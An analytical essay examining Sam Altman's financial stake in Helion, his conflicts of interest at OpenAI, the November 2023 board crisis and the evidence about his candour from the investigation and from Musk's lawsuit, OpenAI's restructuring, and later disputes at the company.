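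Altman stepped down as Oklo's chairman in April 2025, to avoid a conflict of interest if OpenAI bought energy from the company, and as Helion's in March 2026, when he left its board. Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Helion were starting to explore working together "at significant scale", and that he would keep his financial interest in Helion but take no part in negotiations.

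In May 2026 Altman confirmed that he owned about a third of Helion, according to GeekWire. He was testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion from a nonprofit. Financial disclosures in the case valued the stake at roughly $1.65 billion in late 2025. In June 2026 a new funding round valued Helion at $15.5 billion, so if Altman has kept his share, it is now worth about $5 billion.

OpenAI had bought no power from Helion by the time he testified. A 2024 agreement gave it the opportunity to do so later, and the companies signed a second agreement in March 2026. Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Steps Down from Helion Energy Board* described the terms under discussion that month as 5 gigawatts by 2030 and 50 gigawatts by 2035, with OpenAI guaranteed 12.5% of Helion's output. Supplying 5 gigawatts would take 100 plants of Orion's promised size. If that were 12.5% of Helion's output,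 the company would need 800 such plants in 2030. It now expects the first one to reach full power around that year.

An agreement like this can be valuable to Helion's owners long before Helion supplies any electricity. A May 2026 letter from the US House Oversight Committee (2026) cites reporting that Altman proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, at a price that would have raised Helion's value more than sixfold. OpenAI refused, according to Shopifreaks' *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment* (2026), a newsletter's summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. But OpenAI did take rights to buy up to 50 gigawatts, and Helion used those rights to attract other investors.

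Altman testified that he had consistently recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion. When Musk's lawyer asked what that meant, he said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". A recusal of that kind would leave him free to suggest a deal. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, has maintained that Altman was transparent about his investments. The jury rejected Musk's suit later that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's change of structure, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman handled his conflict of interest properly.

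Altman's stake in Helion does not make his energy claim false. He may well have invested because he already believed that the world would need fusion. The stake is a good reason not to take his word for it, but readers can check the claim against the IEA's figures. The conflict of interest matters more for OpenAI's own decisions. Whether the company should commit to buying power from a reactor that has yet to produce net electricity is a difficult judgement, and its chief executive stands to gain if it does.

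## The board crisis: Altman's account and the accounts of others

A company's directors are supposed to police conflicts of interest like the one over Helion. In November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors fired Altman after concluding that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

### Five days in November 2023

That autumn the nonprofit board consisted of Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders: the policy researcher Helen Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the outsiders removed Altman. In a public statement, they cited his lack of candour as the reason but gave no examples. Brockman also lost his board seat and resigned from the company within hours.

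The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, then replaced her two days later with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. They also discussed a merger in which Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever confirmed those talks in court, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Meanwhile, Microsoft hired Altman and offered to match the pay of any employee who followed him.

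By Monday 20 November, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the firing. The next day the two sides agreed on Altman's return. D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined it. Altman did not regain his board seat, and he accepted an investigation into his conduct.

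### What Altman said in Davos

Altman told Bloomberg that the firing had left him "super confused, super caught off-guard", but that "this is the structure". He said he started thinking about what to do next, and considered returning only after some directors called him the following morning. He added on the Zakaria panel that he had first said no because he was "very pissed", but then realised he didn't want to see the company's value destroyed.

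In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that Altman had gathered advisers and lawyers at his home to plan his return, and had insisted that the directors who had voted against him resign. He could have done all this after the morning phone call, so the report is compatible with his account at Davos, but the audience there would not have guessed that he had campaigned to return.

He was proudest of the staff letter. Mass resignation "would have torched everyone's equity", he told Bloomberg, and he took the signatures as a sign of commitment to OpenAI's mission. But the equity also gave employees a reason to want him back. Investors were preparing to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the firing had put that sale at risk. Threatening to resign could protect the shares, and employees had Microsoft's job offer to fall back on if the threat failed. Many employees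 probably did believe in the mission, but their signatures can't show how many.

Altman explained the crisis itself only when Zakaria asked what he had learned from it, "other than trust Satya Nadella". He said the board had been too small and had lacked experience, and that OpenAI had neglected both problems because 2023 was "such a wild year". He said the more important lesson was that people become more stressed, gaining "crazy points", as AI becomes more powerful. He called the crisis "a microcosm" of the tension he expected as the world got closer to AGI, and said OpenAI therefore needed to spend more time thinking about the strange ways things could go wrong. When asked what he would take from 2023 into 2024, he told Axios, "I learned something about board members."

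The point about size is partly right. The board had nine members at the start of 2023, and three left during the year without being replaced. The four who fired Altman were a majority of the remaining six, but they would have needed a fifth vote on a board of nine. The board's size helps explain how they could fire him, but not why they wanted to. Inexperience explains even less, since D'Angelo voted for the firing and then kept his seat on the new board.

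"Neglected" may also be too gentle a word. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who published a biography of Altman in 2025, described "a year-long power struggle about who should be on the board", which would mean the seats stayed empty because people were fighting over them. The quotation comes from TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit*, an AI-written and human-edited summary of a podcast, so the wording may not be exact.

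Altman did not answer the charge that he had not been candid when he spoke in Davos, and news reports seldom pointed this out. *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s board was ‘sort of just neglected’* (Chan and Keaten, 2024) put his explanation in the headline and never mentioned the charge. Axios instead attributed the crisis to an internal debate over growth and guardrails.

### What the lawyers found

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, which gave them far better access than any journalist had. But they were working for a committee of the board that had replaced the people under review. OpenAI released a summary in March 2024 but, according to The New Yorker, never released a written report. Altman recalled that the directors who joined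 later were told the details orally, but a person involved disputed this.

The summary gives some support to each side. WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust had led to the firing and that the old board had acted within its powers. It also found that the directors had moved too fast to hold a full inquiry or let Altman answer their concerns, and had not foreseen the turmoil the firing would cause at the company. The lawyers concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". This finding is narrow, because a board can have good reasons to dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to.

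WilmerHale also concluded that the old board's statement of 17 November "accurately recounted" its decision and its reasons. In that statement, the board said Altman had not been candid with it. So OpenAI's own investigation found that the directors fired Altman because they didn't trust him, a reason he had left out of his account in Davos. WilmerHale did not say publicly whether their distrust was justified.

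Taylor, by then the chairman, told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). Altman regained his seat and conceded slightly more than he had in January, saying he could have handled a dispute with a former director "with more grace and care". Toner and McCauley were less conciliatory. Their joint statement, carried by Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024), repeated what they had told the investigators, that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

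### What the insiders said

Toner gave examples in May 2024, saying that Altman had withheld information from the board about ChatGPT's release and his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund, and had misinformed it about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said that two executives had reported "psychological abuse" and supplied screenshots as evidence. Toner knew first-hand what Altman had told the board, but relied on the executives for what happened inside the company. She was also defending her own decision to remove Altman, which had led to the loss of her board seat.

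Hagey had no such stake, but she relied on insiders who did. In her account, as summarised in TBPN's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), Murati complained to the board of years of dysfunction under Altman, and Sutskever sent Toner self-destructing files documenting what he considered lies by Altman. The directors also discovered that Altman had misrepresented the safety approvals for some enhancements to GPT-4. Transformer's *Book Review*, which covers Hagey's biography and another book on OpenAI, concluded that both portray Altman as habitually deceptive but careful never to leave "a fully-smoking gun". This might explain why the original statement contained no examples, since a long series of small incidents is hard to put into a press release.

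These accounts can be true even if, as WilmerHale found, the firing did not arise from concerns about product safety. A director who learns that Altman was wrong about a safety approval may not think the product is dangerous, but will have trouble believing what he says afterward. Axios's version, in which the board and Altman fell out over guardrails, is harder to reconcile with the finding.

Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that the documents added by The New Yorker's investigation included memos compiled by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Both men have since become Altman's competitors, but that is a weaker reason to discount the memos because they wrote them while working at OpenAI.

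### What came out in court

The fullest evidence came from Musk's lawsuit, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk's lawyers made Altman's honesty central to their case, and Altman's former colleagues had to testify about it, although the jury did not have to decide why the board had fired him.

Toner testified by video that there had been "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that she traced the decision to Sutskever, who had approached her with his own concerns. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. The board had asked him for the memo, and he said it ran to 52 pages. The New Yorker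 described a dossier of about 70, perhaps because it counted attachments or other people's material.

Sutskever also testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. That dates his doubts to at least November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. They must have begun before the "wild year" Altman blamed in Davos, so the stress of 2023 can't be the whole explanation.

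Sutskever could gain or lose from testimony that damages OpenAI. He runs a competing company, Safe Superintelligence, but he also told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion. His decision to back Altman's return in 2023 doesn't weaken his testimony much either. He said he did it to keep the company from being destroyed, which doesn't mean he had decided the memo was wrong.

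Murati's testimony was also damaging, judging by the Khaleej Times headline *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Her name had been the first on the staff letter demanding Altman's return, and Sutskever's came soon after. Both were among the executives who had complained most seriously about Altman, so the letter is poor evidence that the people closest to him trusted him.

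Altman told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings, and OpenAI's lead lawyer accused Musk's side of "character assassination", according to Devdiscourse's *Musk's failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars*. Musk's lawyer cited eight witnesses who said that Altman had lied or misled people, according to The Standard's *Musk's failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars*. One of the eight was Musk, who owned a rival AI company.

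On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, notes that the verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it at once. The jurors did not decide the substance of the claims or whether Altman had been honest. Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). The judge had suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because the timing of the suit was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. No ruling on the appeal had been reported by early December 2026.

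Toner, Sutskever and WilmerHale all support the view that the directors fired Altman because they had stopped trusting him. It remains unclear how far he deserved that distrust. WilmerHale's lawyers, who had the best chance to check the individual accusations against the documents, did not say publicly whether any of them were true.

### The AGI clause and the board's powers

In Davos, Altman said he wanted to fill the board first and look at OpenAI's structure later. "We'll never be a traditional company," he told Bloomberg.

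The AGI clause was one of the oddest parts of that structure. The directors of a nonprofit could declare that OpenAI had reached AGI and so cut off their largest investor just as the technology became most valuable. Altman had a reason to play down this power in the Economist interview, because Nadella, whose company stood to lose by it, was also taking part.

The clause became much weaker in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and signed a new agreement with Microsoft. OpenAI could still declare that it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts had to verify the claim. A declaration could still end revenue sharing between the companies and Microsoft's access to some research, but Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI.

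The restructuring turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of it and Microsoft 27%. By late 2026 the foundation's stake had shrunk to 22.5% and Microsoft's to 23.3%. The foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive, though Goldman describes the change as the end of the nonprofit board's "sole control" over the business.

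The foundation still has the formal power to remove Altman if it were determined to. The directors of 2023 had more direct power and lost anyway, because almost all the staff were ready to leave and Microsoft was ready to hire them. OpenAI's valuation has since risen from $80 billion in October 2023 to $852 billion by May 2026, so investors and employees would have far more to lose from another attempt.

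OpenAI did act on the part of Altman's lesson about the board's size. In March 2024 it added three directors besides Altman, all of whom had run or advised large organisations. It also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. These are sensible preparations for a dispute, but they can't make directors believe a chief executive they distrust.

### More strain, as forecast?

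Altman thought that OpenAI would probably face worse than the board crisis. The next dispute came in May 2024, when it emerged that departing employees could lose their equity if they refused to sign agreements not to criticise the company. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision, and critics accused him of lying. Twelve former employees repeated the accusation in a court filing in 2025. Like the board crisis, this dispute was about his candour, and it could have arisen even if AGI were not approaching.

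In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported that the company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. The three disputed this and said OpenAI was putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

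The dispute fits Altman's forecast, since outside evaluation matters more as models become more dangerous. But OpenAI's growth could also explain it, and more simply. The company had 770 employees during the board crisis and about 4,500 in 2026, and disputes become more likely when almost six times as many people are involved. Altman never said how much tension he expected or how to measure it.
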